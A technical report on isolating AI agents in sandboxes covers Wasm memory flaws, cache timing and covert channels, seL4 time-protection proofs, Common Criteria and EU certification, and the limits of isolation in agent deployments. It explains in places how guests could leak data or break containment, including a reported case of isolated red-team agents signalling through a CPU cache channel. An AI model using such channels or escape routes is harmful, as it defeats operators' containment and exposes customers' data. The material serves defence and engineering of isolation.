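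For the sales example, Pyodide would probably be enough, because it includes a version of SQLite that can read `sales.db`. A coding agent would soon run into problems. Python packages that contain C code need a special Wasm build, which may not exist, and support for threads is limited. WASI has no call for starting another process, so a script can't run `git`, a compiler or a shell in the usual way. A host can supply a function that runs shell commands, but those commands then run outside the sandbox.

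Wasm also doesn't prevent memory errors inside the guest. Suppose a C library reads an image into a 64-byte array stored just before the output file's name in linear memory. A malicious image with 80 bytes of data can overwrite that name. All 80 bytes are within linear memory, so no bounds check fails, and the library may then overwrite a different file in the guest's folder. Ordinary programs can mark some memory as read-only, but linear memory has no such protection, so even constants can change. If an agent handles files from several customers, the operator should use a separate guest for each, so that a malicious file can't affect another customer's data.

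## Can proofs rule out leaks through timing and shared hardware?

No complete system yet has a proof that rules out leaks through timing and shared hardware. Researchers have proved that a kernel can prevent leaks through caches and similar hardware on a single core if the kernel and the processor meet certain conditions. In September 2026, they were still working on the proof that seL4 meets the conditions for the kernel.

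### How a true theorem can coexist with a leak

Suppose guests A and B take turns on one core and share a cache. A reads some of its own data, which brings that data into the cache. B then runs, and its data pushes some of A's out. When A reads its data again, the parts that were pushed out take longer to read, so A learns something about what B did even though A has touched only its own memory.

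seL4's confidentiality theorem is still true, because its model of the machine has no caches and, as Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) point out in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, no concept of time. Branch predictors, which guess a program's next jump from its recent history, can leak in the same way. So can TLBs and prefetchers, which load data before a program asks for it. All of these change how fast a program runs but not its results, so the description of the processor that programmers and verifiers rely on leaves them out. Guests on different cores can also affect each other's speed by competing for a shared cache or for the bus to memory.

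### Unwitting victims and willing senders

In a *side channel*, a victim leaks information unintentionally, such as an encryption program whose memory accesses depend on its key. In a *covert channel*, the sender and receiver cooperate. Covert channels can carry more data because the sender can choose a signal that is easy to read, while a side-channel attacker has to follow the victim's timing and filter out noise.

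*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) argues that covert channels are impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where virtual machines can contact the outside world anyway, and that defences there should target side channels. The case is different for an agent's guest with no network connection, because an attacker who controls code in both that guest and a connected one can use a covert channel between them to send private data out. According to *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in separate microVMs could signal to each other through shared hardware when asked to.

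*Speculative execution* blurs the distinction between accidental and deliberate leaks. A processor often guesses which way a branch will go and starts executing that path early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, leaving registers and memory unchanged, but traces remain in the cache. The Spectre attacks used this to make a victim's harmless code briefly handle a secret and leave a trace that depended on it. As Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, this in effect turns innocent code into a deliberate sender. A defence that stops only side channels from ordinary execution is therefore not enough.

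### Partition, flush and pad

Ge and colleagues proposed *time protection* as the counterpart of memory protection. Whenever two isolated domains share hardware that retains traces of past activity, the kernel must either divide that hardware between them or reset it before the next domain runs.

The kernel can divide the larger caches because they use physical addresses, and the kernel controls who gets which frame. If a cache of size S can hold each piece of memory in any of w places, and pages have size P, then frames fall into

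S / (w × P)

groups, called *colours*, that never compete for space. An Arm board in the study has a 1-megabyte cache with w = 16, which gives 16 colours for 4-kilobyte pages. The colour is the last hexadecimal digit of the frame number, so frame 0x9F has colour F. If A gets frames ending in 0 to 7 and B gets the rest, neither can push the other's data out of this cache.

Colouring the guests' memory isn't enough, because the kernel's code also occupies the cache. In a test on x86, a sender signalled by making one of three system calls or none, with all four choices equally likely. The receiver obtained an average of 0.79 bits out of a possible 2 every 2 milliseconds, a rate that would leak a 128-bit key in about a third of a second. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, a *kernel clone*, in memory of that domain's colours. The leak fell to 0.0006 bits,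 which they regard as negligible.

The small caches inside each core can't be divided like this. On the x86 machine, the formula gives a single colour for them. The kernel has to flush them on a switch, along with the TLBs and branch predictors. Flushing can itself leak, because it takes longer if B has changed a lot of cached data that the processor must write back to memory. The kernel therefore pads the switch to a constant length. In outline, a switch from B to A works like this:

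1. A timer interrupt stops B at time T.
2. The kernel blocks B's device interrupts and switches to A's kernel clone.
3. It flushes the state inside the core.
4. It reads the few pieces of data that the clones still share, so that A should always find them in the cache.
5. It waits until T + W, where W is the longest time the switch can take, and then lets A run.

### Leakage and cost on real processors

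Ge and colleagues measured each channel as *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the receiver learns from each signal. This equals H(X) − H(X | Y), the uncertainty about the signal X minus the uncertainty that remains after the receiver has seen the timing Y. Random noise produces a small positive estimate even where there is no leak, so they shuffled the timings 100 times and calculated a threshold from the results. They counted an estimate as evidence of a leak only if it was above this threshold, and they dismissed anything below about 1 millibit (a thousandth of a bit).

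The table gives their results in millibits, with the threshold in brackets:

| Shared hardware | x86, unprotected | x86, time protection | Arm, unprotected | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Level 1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
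| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

On Arm, no estimate exceeds its threshold, though some thresholds are high enough to hide a small leak. On x86, the level 2 cache still leaks clearly. That leak disappeared when the team flushed every cache and switched off the data prefetcher. Flushing every cache took up to 0.52 milliseconds on x86 and 1.15 on Arm, or about 5% and 12% of a 10-millisecond time slot. Flushing only the level 1 caches took 27 and 45 microseconds, less than half a percent of the slot. Padding adds more time, and each domain has less cache to use.

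Buckley and colleagues repeated the kernel test on a RISC-V processor with a simpler signal. The leak was 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel and 0.1 millibits with separate kernels, which is equal to the threshold. Such measurements can reveal a leak but can't show that none exists, since a different attack might succeed.

### What the hardware has to provide

Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* says that complete time protection is not possible on present hardware. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that none of the mainstream processors tested by Ge's group could flush all the state inside a core, and none had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time. The x86 machine couldn't flush its level 1 caches separately, so the kernel had to displace their contents with its own, relying on undocumented details of how the processor replaces cached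 data.

Sison adds that colouring is too rigid because it divides a cache into equal regions at fixed positions. This would be a serious problem for agent platforms, which may need hundreds of guests, because a board with 16 colours can separate at most 16 domains, each with a sixteenth of the memory.

Researchers at ETH Zürich have built the missing features into Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform. An instruction called `fence.t` flushes everything inside the core and waits until a set time. According to measurements cited by Buckley and colleagues, it enlarges the processor core by 0.4% and takes no longer than flushing the level 1 data cache. Cheshire's last-level cache also allows partitions of different sizes, which the kernel can flush separately. A RISC-V task group is considering `fence.t` for the standard instruction set, and the company PlanV plans to verify its implementation formally.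 These features don't help operators of existing x86 or Arm servers.

### The theorem about touched addresses

Usually only the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor orders its memory accesses or chooses what to remove from a cache, so a proof can't predict A's timings. Buckley and colleagues instead prove that B's secrets can't affect those timings.

For each step of the kernel, they collect the *touched addresses*, a set that contains every address the kernel might access and possibly some that it won't. The proof covers every sequence of reads, writes and flushes within that set. In simplified form, the theorem is:

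> Suppose the kernel already prevents leaks through memory, each step touches only addresses that belong to the running domain, and every domain switch flushes and pads correctly. Then no secret reaches hardware state that another domain can observe while it runs.

B's secrets can affect B's part of the divided caches, which A can't observe. They can also affect the state inside the core, which the flush resets, and the time at which the switch finishes, which the padding makes constant. Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof.

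This method also avoids the `pick_A` problem. It doesn't need a deterministic specification, which nobody could write without knowing how the hardware behaves. The theorem allows any sequence within the set, so it should also hold for C code that touches only the predicted addresses.

The theorem still depends on the hardware. The flush must reset everything inside the core, and frames of different colours must never compete. The order of memory accesses may depend only on state that the running domain is allowed to observe. The theorem covers one core without *hyperthreads* (streams of instructions that a core runs simultaneously) and excludes memory buses, memory controllers, heat and power use. It also covers only domains that don't communicate at all.

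The padding is easier to verify because the proof doesn't depend on how long individual instructions take. In *seL4 Research Update*, Heiser (2022) proposed modelling the clock as a counter that only goes up and proving that the waiting loop ends once the counter reaches T + W. Someone must still show that W is long enough. The seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme lists a new analysis of worst-case execution times on RISC-V as current work.

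Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in step 4 of the switch when they formalised the design. Reading the shared data in advance doesn't guarantee a fixed cache state unless you know how the cache replaces its contents. They believe seL4's domain scheduler makes the step unnecessary, because the only data still shared would be public scheduling information that the kernel always reads in the same order.

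### How far the proof had come by September 2026

The theorem won't apply to seL4 until someone proves that the real kernel touches only the right addresses. The first attempt had the specification record each address as the kernel used it. This broke many existing proofs, which assumed that reading memory changes nothing, because every read now changed the record. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counted about 685 places where proofs were still broken after the first repairs, excluding those at lower levels.

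The work stopped when its Australian funding ran out and restarted with German money in 2025. The group now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and is trying to prove an invariant, that no reference to a kernel object points outside that set. In September 2026 it was working on the proof for the abstract specification and on extending it to the C code. The proof is for 64-bit RISC-V, so even when complete it won't cover the 64-bit Arm configuration that suits agents best.

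### One-way messages that leak backwards

Agents need to exchange data with other programs, which the theorem doesn't allow yet. Suppose the policy lets guest A send data to a filter F but forbids any flow back. If they share a buffer, F's reads can push other parts of the buffer out of the cache. A can then detect what F read by timing its own accesses, although F has written nothing. Notifications can also leak information, because the time the kernel takes to deliver one can depend on F's state.

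Trustworthy Systems has tested several remedies. Copying the data between separate buffers during the switch closed the channel, but added roughly 19–34% overhead per page. Reserving cache colours for shared buffers uses up a scarce resource, and the channel still leaked when the group tried to reset the cache by reading data in advance. The group is now using Cheshire's adjustable cache, and in September it was adding the padding needed to flush one partition. The proof for one-way communication comes after that.

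### Sharing less hardware

Until suitable processors are available, operators can reduce these leaks by having guests share less hardware. *Core scheduling*, for example, lets guests run on hyperthreads of the same core at the same time only if they trust each other.

| Measure | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core scheduling | State left behind when guests take turns, caches shared between cores | Some hyperthreads stand idle |
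| A separate core for each guest | Shared caches, memory bus | The core is idle whenever its guest is |
| No shared memory, separate colours | State inside the core, memory bus | More memory, less cache per guest |
| One tenant per machine | Anything between that tenant's own guests | Nobody else can use the spare capacity |

Separate cores are probably the best trade-off for guests that hold secrets, but agents use them inefficiently. An agent's guest often waits while the model writes the next command. If it runs code 10% of the time, its dedicated core is idle for the other 90%. Ge and colleagues considered a ban on sharing processors unacceptable because cloud businesses depend on high utilisation. Clouds can give up shared memory more easily. Ge and colleagues knew of no public cloud that merged identical pages from different virtual machines, which saves memory but allows side channels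 even when the pages are read-only.

Giving each customer a separate machine provides the strongest protection between customers. It doesn't stop two agents of the same customer from signalling to each other, so an operator who wants to prevent that also has to put those agents on separate machines.

### Nitro and WebAssembly

Amazon's confidentiality theorem about the Nitro Isolation Engine could rule out timing leaks only if the states it compares included caches and a clock, and Amazon doesn't appear to claim that they do. Amazon mainly relies on its policies for sharing hardware to prevent these leaks. According to AWS, virtual machines on Nitro servers don't share memory pages, and only some cheaper types share cores, by taking turns. Virtual machines on the same processor may still compete for its last-level cache and memory bus.

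The WebAssembly proofs offer less, because the models behind vWasm and VeriWasm include neither timing nor speculation. A bounds check that is correct in the model may not stop the processor from starting a forbidden load before the check finishes. CT-Wasm does address timing, but it helps well-meaning programmers protect their programs' secrets and doesn't confine a hostile guest.

Time protection is also harder to use when many WebAssembly guests run in one process. The kernel flushes and pads when it switches between domains, but not when the runtime switches between guests within a process, because it can't detect those switches. To benefit, the operator would have to give each guest a process in its own domain and accept the slower switches.

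## What does certification of a separation kernel establish?

Certification establishes that evaluators examined one version of a product, in a stated configuration, and accepted the evidence that it meets a written set of requirements. At the highest levels, the evidence includes a mathematical model of the design. But Common Criteria, the main international scheme, doesn't require a machine-checked proof that the code matches the model.

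### Several machines in one

A *separation kernel* makes one computer behave like several separate ones that can communicate only through specified channels. Rushby proposed it in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) because security kernels of the time imposed one policy on the whole system, and some ordinary programs had to break that policy. For example, a program managing a printer queue had to delete files after printing them, which the secrecy rules forbade. Designers exempted such programs, and then had to verify them along with the kernel.

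One of his examples is a device that encrypts messages between a computer and a network. A "red" component receives the readable data and passes it through a cipher to a "black" component, which sends it out. Red also has to send unencrypted packet headers to black, so a small program called the censor checks that this traffic looks like headers. If each component had its own box and cables, the censor would be the only software whose correctness mattered for secrecy. A separation kernel provides the same isolation and connections on a single processor, and it needs no code specific to encryption.

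To show that the kernel provides no other lines, Rushby suggested "cutting" the permitted ones:

1. Two components can communicate only through some shared object X. Replace X with X1 wherever the sender uses it and with X2 wherever the receiver does.
2. Do this for every permitted channel.
3. Prove that the components are now completely isolated. If red can still affect black, the kernel contains a channel that nobody declared.

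Step 3 has six conditions. In them, RED(s) is the state of red's imaginary private machine when the real machine is in state s, and BLACK(s) is the same for black. Two of the conditions apply when the kernel carries out an operation for red that takes the real machine from s to t. RED(t) must be the state that red's private machine would have reached, and BLACK(t) must equal BLACK(s). The other four conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Rushby's later unwinding conditions grew out of the same idea.

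The kernel he described, for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, took up about 5,000 words of memory. It banned DMA, so it did not need the assumption about DMA that seL4's proofs rely on. It also let each program run until it yielded the processor, which was fine for a device with a few known programs but would let a hostile guest run forever.

Military designers used separation kernels to handle data at several levels of secrecy on one processor, an approach called MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security). Aircraft makers wanted them so they could replace many single-purpose computers with a few shared ones. The ARINC 653 standard gives each program on such a computer fixed memory and time slots. The rules for avionics software, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, require the most evidence for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. A less critical program on the same computer can be approved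 with less evidence if the kernel keeps it from disturbing the others.

### How Common Criteria works

A *protection profile* sets out security requirements for a type of product, such as separation kernels. A *security target* lists the claims made for one product, the threats it addresses and the assumptions about its surroundings. The developer pays a licensed laboratory to check the claims, and a national authority supervises the laboratory.

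The scheme also defines seven *evaluation assurance levels* (EALs). They measure how much evidence the evaluators examined, not how many security features the product has:

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
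| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

"Semiformal" means written in a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as certain diagrams. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the evaluation included some requirements beyond that level.

Even EAL7 requires formal verification only of the design. The developer has to model the security policy mathematically and prove that formal descriptions of the design agree with each other. Evaluators also examine the source code, but the developer can explain how it corresponds to the design without proving it formally. A developer could prove that a design checks the owner of every frame and then forget the check in the C code. The evaluators would have to catch the omission by reading or testing the code.

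### The case of INTEGRITY-178B

INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel used in aircraft and made by the American company Green Hills Software. In August 2005, the company announced that the kernel was under evaluation at "EAL6+" against the US government's Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP), and that no operating system had previously gone beyond EAL5+ (Green Hills Software, 2005). The evaluation finished in 2008.

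The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US scheme. Its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) states that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level", although the result is widely known as an EAL6+ certificate. The SKPP had so many requirements of its own that they matched none of the seven levels. The product met the profile's "High Robustness" requirements instead, and the evaluators had to develop much of their method as they went along.

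For the formal part, engineers at Rockwell Collins modelled the kernel in the theorem prover ACL2. The theorem was a later version of one by Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet, which says in simplified form:

> Take two states in which the same partition is running, and any piece of memory m. If the states agree on m, and on all the running partition's memory from which the policy allows information to flow into m, then m has the same contents in both states after the next step.

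Suppose partition A is running and a piece of memory m belongs to partition B. If the policy allows no flow from A to B, nothing A has stored can affect what m contains afterwards. This resembles the step consistency condition for noninterference, applied to individual pieces of memory.

To connect the model to the C code, the engineers gave the most detailed version of the model much the same structure as the code, and reviewers compared the two by hand. This is easier than comparing code with a very abstract specification, but a reviewer can still misread a line. For seL4, the proof assistant checks the match between model and code.

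NIAP's report also describes how the kernel was tested. The developer's automated tests exercised every instruction and decision branch, and the evaluators reran them all. A team from the US National Security Agency (NSA) then attacked the kernel and concluded that it could resist attackers with "high attack potential".

Tests with full coverage are valuable, but they can miss errors that depend on particular data. The early version of SeKVM, for example, checked the owner of only the first of the 512 small pages in a large page. If a tester offers one large page that belongs entirely to the host and another that belongs entirely to a guest, the kernel correctly accepts the first and refuses the second. These tests execute every instruction and both outcomes of the check without revealing the fault, but an attempt to prove the code correct would fail.

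### What the certificate covered

The evaluated product was one release of the kernel on one model of circuit board with one type of PowerPC processor. It had no file system, command line or user logins, and the evaluated configuration excluded device drivers that run with kernel privilege. A trained and trusted person had to write a fixed configuration file before the machine started. When Green Hills Software brought a newer release to the same board and processor, NIAP published another validation report for that release.

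The certificate is unsuitable for agents' code because the evaluation assumes that, if the kernel has covert channels, the programs running on it are trustworthy enough not to exploit them. That is reasonable when an aircraft maker chooses every program, but an isolation layer for agents has to assume that the programs are untrustworthy. The kernel could close most covert channels and slow down the rest, with some loss of performance. Customers who wanted to limit leakage to a specific number of bits per second needed a separate analysis from the developer, which didn't normally come with the product.

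The NSA withdrew the SKPP in 2011, explaining that conformance to the profile did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. In Rushby's encryption device, for example, even a perfect kernel can't keep messages secret if the censor lets readable ones through, and certifying the kernel doesn't cover the censor. The withdrawal was therefore not evidence of a flaw in INTEGRITY-178B, but it left the United States without a current profile for this type of kernel.

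### PikeOS and pKVM

PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, is a separation kernel for aircraft, trains and cars. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified version 5.1.3 at EAL5+ in 2022. The version of Common Criteria then in use didn't require a formal model at that level, but researchers in the European project EURO-MILS had already modelled the kernel's interface in Isabelle/HOL. The project also wrote a protection profile for operating systems, *Multiple Independent Levels of Security* (2016). Earlier, the Verisoft XT project had used the C verifier VCC on parts of the PikeOS code. Neither project verified the whole kernel.

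Android's pKVM ("protected KVM") is closer to SeKVM. A small hypervisor runs at privilege level 2 on Arm phones and prevents the main Android system, whose Linux kernel runs at level 1, from accessing the memory of protected virtual machines. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had received SESIP Level 5 certification. SESIP is a scheme for connected devices that borrows from Common Criteria. Level 5, its highest level, includes the most demanding class of penetration testing but doesn't require a proof of the code.

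pKVM therefore has strong evidence from attackers and is in use on many phones, whereas SeKVM has a theorem but remains a research prototype. Both mainly protect guests from the host, not the host from its guests.

### What each kind of evidence misses

A certificate and a proof fail to catch different mistakes:

| Problem | High-level certification | Proof of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check that matters only for rare data | Reviewers and tests may miss it | The proof fails |
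| Assembly code that forgets to save a register | Tests may find it | Usually assumed not to happen |
| Altered copy delivered to the customer | Evaluators check the delivery process | Assumes that the right code is running |
| Installation guide that leads to unsafe settings | Evaluators follow the guide | Outside the theorem |
| Timing channel | Analysis and estimates, sometimes excluded by assumption | Usually outside the model |
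| New release | Needs a new or extended evaluation | Needs updated proofs |

seL4's history includes examples of both. An evaluator who followed the instructions and compared the result with the security target could well have noticed the default settings that, until July 2026, built an unverified kernel for some Arm boards. On the other hand, the defect record of seL4's verified code would be very hard to match by review and testing alone.

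A certificate also depends on the judgement of a laboratory that the developer pays, although the authority's supervision reduces this conflict of interest. Anyone can recheck a proof if the evidence is public, but Green Hills Software's full evaluation report is proprietary.

### Why seL4's proofs didn't bring a certificate

According to seL4's *Verification*, the proofs go beyond what Common Criteria and DO-178C require "for software development at their most stringent levels". That is plausible for the correctness of the code, but development is only part of an evaluation. A sponsor also has to pay for the work and provide manuals, test records, and procedures for delivery and for fixing flaws, none of which the proofs supply.

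A certificate also suits a product that rarely changes, whereas the seL4 project fixes bugs only in its latest version. Customers buy the kernel as part of a product, such as a drone or a network device, whose drivers and applications need evidence too. Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, has written a manual on building certifiable safety-critical systems with it. In its 2026 talk, Kry10 describes the manual as a step towards certified systems, with the kernel's isolation as part of the argument for certification.

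A panel at the seL4 Summit discussed why authorities don't require proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's programme, regulators hesitate to require a method that has too few tools and trained people, and companies are reluctant to invest in tools or training until regulation creates a market.

### Proofs in avionics rules

Aviation certification already allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests, under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011. The developer must show that the method is sound and justify each assumption. If the analysis covers only source code, the developer must also show that the result still holds for the compiled program, and seL4's translation validation would help with this. Some tests on the real hardware remain necessary. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs for A380 software before DO-333 was published.

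### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the European Union and will apply in full from December 2027. Manufacturers can follow a *harmonised standard*, and authorities will then presume that the product complies. The European standards body ETSI is writing one for operating systems, EN 304 626.

Early drafts didn't mention formal verification, so a manufacturer with a verified kernel would still have had to run static analysis for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. June Andronick, who leads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions, for proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. All three had been accepted into the draft by the time of the 2026 summit.

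The April draft of ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) allows a functional correctness proof to replace static analysis only if the proof covers "all security-relevant parts of the product" and comes with a list of assumptions detailed enough for someone to check them on the running system. A manufacturer couldn't meet these requirements with seL4's proofs alone if the product also contained an unverified network driver.

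Most of the profiles for computers and servers also require one of the following: tests that reach at least 95% of the program's statements, tests of extreme input values, or a memory-safe language. A proof is not one of the options, so the makers of a verified kernel in C would still have to produce some of the weaker evidence that Andronick wanted to make unnecessary. The draft defines the proofs of integrity and confidentiality, but no profile requires them. Even for a server with many untrusted users, a manufacturer may document the risk of leaks through shared hardware instead of preventing them.

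The standard wasn't yet in force in November 2026, and its wording could still change. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide last checked on 11 November, the public comment periods had closed and the drafts were awaiting a formal vote. The EU had not yet listed any standard for the Act in its Official Journal, which it must do before authorities presume compliance.

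### The UK's experience with seL4

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has used seL4 without waiting for a certificate. It began studying the kernel in 2016, working out how the proofs fit into its own methods of assessing secure systems. It has since invested in the seL4 ecosystem and helped build products based on the kernel. The abstract of its 2026 talk mentions real deployments but doesn't name them. A government agency with its own experts can judge a proof's assumptions directly, which most companies that run agents can't do.

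### Are there certificates for agents' sandboxes?

None of these schemes has a category for AI agent sandboxes. ETSI's *prEN 304 626 V1.0.1*, the August draft for operating systems, leaves out hypervisors and container runtimes. The closest European rules are likely to come from ETSI's *prEN 304 635 V1.0.1*, which covers both and was at the same stage in November. The Act puts hypervisors and container runtimes in a stricter class of products that generally requires an outside assessment.

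An operator could also ask for a Common Criteria evaluation with a security target written for agents. The target would have to assume hostile guests, including guests that cooperate through covert channels, and cover creating and removing guests while the system runs. INTEGRITY-178B's security target did neither, so an operator couldn't reuse its certificate for this purpose even if the kernel were suitable.

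## Which guarantees survive in a real agent deployment?

In a real deployment, a proof can still guarantee that one agent's code can't read or change another agent's memory, provided each agent has its own virtual machine on a verified layer and the proof's assumptions hold. No proof covers graphics processors, the program that starts the sandboxes, the credentials inside them or the network services they may use.

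Suppose a service runs agent A's code for one customer and agent B's for another. Each agent works on its customer's private repository and has an API key for that customer's account with an outside company. Both agents download software from the same package server. The operator wants to keep each agent from reaching the other's code and key, and assumes that either agent may be following an attacker's instructions.

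### Four ways to run the two agents

The operator could choose one of these stacks:

- MicroVMs: each agent has a Firecracker microVM, and both run on one Linux server.
- Cloud instances: each agent has its own *instance*, Amazon's word for a rented virtual machine, on a Graviton5 processor.
- seL4: each agent has a Linux guest on the verified 64-bit Arm configuration, in its own scheduling domain.
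- WebAssembly: each agent's code is a module, and both run in one Wasmtime process.

The table shows what separates A from B in late 2026 and what has to be true for the separation to hold.

| | MicroVMs | Graviton5 instances | Linux guests on seL4 | WebAssembly modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary between A and B | KVM, the rest of the host's Linux kernel, Firecracker | Nitro Isolation Engine | seL4 and the shared network components | Checks in the compiled code, Wasmtime |
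| Theorem | None | Integrity and confidentiality, with exceptions, for the core hypercalls | Functional correctness, plus integrity and confidentiality (both completed during 2026) | None for the whole boundary, only for most AArch64 lowering rules |
| Configuration | Current versions, filter on host calls | One agent per instance, no bare metal | Verified build settings, one core, correct capabilities | Current version, default protections, few imports |
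| Boot and attestation | Operator's job | AWS checks the server, operator can attest the instance | Boot code assumed correct, attestation is the operator's job | Operator's job |
| Devices | Host's drivers and IOMMU settings | Nitro cards, unproved PCI code in the engine | Every driver and device that uses DMA | Host's functions and operating system |
| Trusted compilers | rustc, the kernel's C compiler | rustc | GCC | rustc, Cranelift |
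| Timing | Depends on how the operator assigns cores | Separate cores, some shared hardware | A and B take turns on one core | A and B share a process |

For this service, the Graviton5 column is the most practical of those with a theorem. The seL4 column has stronger public evidence, but the operator would have to build most of the platform. The seL4 security proofs are also recent. In May 2026 the seL4 Foundation still listed the integrity proof for this configuration as in progress, and it announced the complete set of proofs later that year.

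### Two agents in one instance

Amazon's theorem guarantees isolation between instances, so it separates agents A and B only if the operator gives each its own instance. The operator might instead run both agents in containers on one larger instance. If A then escapes from its container and overwrites B's repository, the Linux kernel inside the instance has failed to isolate them. The integrity theorem still holds because no other virtual machine has changed.

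Sharing an instance is tempting because a separate one is more than an agent needs to run a short script occasionally. The smallest M9g instance has one virtual processor and 4 GB of memory, according to AWS, and it has to boot a complete operating system.

A compromise would be to run microVMs inside a Graviton5 instance, which requires *nested virtualisation*, meaning a hypervisor inside a virtual machine. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) reported in March that Amazon had added this feature for three families of instances. By late November, AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* listed 18 families, all with Intel processors rather than Graviton5, so customers could not use nested virtualisation and the engine together. Even if Amazon adds Graviton5, the theorem will cover only the outer boundary. According to the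 same page, customers are responsible for securing the inner hypervisor and its virtual machines.

Nested virtualisation can also weaken a stack by giving guests access to more of the hypervisor's code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that programs in a guest of the sandbox product arrakis could use KVM's control interface by default. An operator whose agents don't need to start virtual machines should switch this off.

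Renting a whole server probably doesn't help either. Amazon sells Graviton5 machines in a "bare metal" size, on which a customer can run KVM and Firecracker. But according to AWS's *Passive communications design*, no hypervisor runs on the server's processor in that mode. The engine is part of the Nitro Hypervisor, so it presumably doesn't run there. However, AWS's announcement of the R9g and R9gd families says that these instances feature the engine and lists the bare-metal size without mentioning an exception.

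An operator on Graviton5 therefore has to choose between the engine and microVMs. gVisor can work without hardware virtualisation, so it can still add a second, unproved boundary inside an instance.

### Timing is weaker on seL4 than on Graviton5

seL4's theorem doesn't cover timing, and neither does the engine's, as far as Amazon has said, but the two stacks leave different amounts of hardware shared. According to AWS, Amazon's instances don't share level 1 or level 2 caches, except for the cheaper types that share cores. Graviton5 has one thread per core, according to CloudPrice's *m8gd.metal-48xl vs m9gd.metal-48xl*, so hyperthreads aren't a concern.

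On the verified seL4 configuration, A and B take turns on a single core, so each can measure the traces the other leaves there. Running separate copies of seL4 on separate cores would avoid this, but no proof covers that arrangement. Amazon's arrangement is a design decision without a proof, but it protects against this leak better than a theorem that does not cover the caches.

### What attestation can show

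How does anyone know that the intended software is running? *Attestation* provides evidence in the form of a signed statement. In outline:

1. While A's machine boots, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads. A protected component records these hashes.
2. The component signs them with a key that A's software can't read.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list that the operator has approved. It releases A's API key only if they match.

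On Amazon's cloud, a virtual security chip called NitroTPM provides the signed evidence. According to Wilson, attestation of whole instances dates from 2025, and suitably prepared machine images can provide cryptographic proof of what is running.

A matching hash identifies software but doesn't show that it is correct. An approved image that contains a vulnerable library still matches. The agent also writes its scripts after the machine has booted, so the boot hashes are the same whether A is doing its job or following an attacker's instructions. The evidence AWS describes concerns the integrity of the instance. For the layer beneath it, the customer has to trust that Amazon loaded the version of the engine it verified.

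The seL4 proofs assume that the right kernel is in memory. Attestation could support that assumption, because a signed hash could show that the loaded file is the one built with the verified settings. But the operator would need a board that can measure its own boot software, and would have to trust that hardware too.

### GPUs and other passed-through devices

Suppose A wants to train a small model and needs a GPU. A GPU runs its own programs, has its own memory and reaches the server's memory through direct memory access (DMA). None of the isolation theorems includes a model of a GPU.

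The operator could pass the whole GPU through to A. The IOMMU must then restrict the GPU to A's frames, and in mid-2026 no proof covered that restriction on any of the four stacks. If the restriction is wrong, A can make the GPU copy B's memory.

A second problem arises when A finishes and B gets the same GPU. The Nitro Isolation Engine fills ordinary memory frames with zeros before reuse, but someone also has to clear the GPU's memory and registers. If A changed the GPU's firmware, the change might survive a reset. Letting A and B use the GPU at the same time is riskier still, because their separation then depends on a large driver and on firmware that outsiders usually can't inspect.

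The same problems apply, on a smaller scale, to any passed-through network card or disk controller. A Graviton5 instance may have no GPU to isolate, since CloudPrice lists no GPU or other accelerator for the bare-metal M9gd machine. An agent there could send its work to a GPU server over the network, which keeps the device away from the agent's memory but adds another service that both customers share. For WebAssembly, a host function has to pass the work to the GPU, so that function and the driver behind it become part of the boundary.

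The safest arrangement is to reserve a GPU for one customer.

### The program that starts the sandboxes

Every stack needs a control program, often called an orchestrator. When a job arrives for B, the orchestrator looks up B's repository and key, creates a sandbox, copies both into it and deletes the sandbox after the job finishes.

Suppose customers A and B submit jobs at the same time, and a bug makes the program that sets up their sandboxes load A's repository into both. The isolation layer works correctly and keeps everyone else from reading the copy in B's sandbox, but B can read it. Every isolation theorem takes the assignment of data to guests as given, so it still holds when that assignment is wrong.

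Saved images create a similar risk. A platform may start guests quickly by booting one, saving its memory and copying that memory for each new guest. If the control program saves the image after it has inserted A's key, every guest copied from it receives the key without breaking any boundary.

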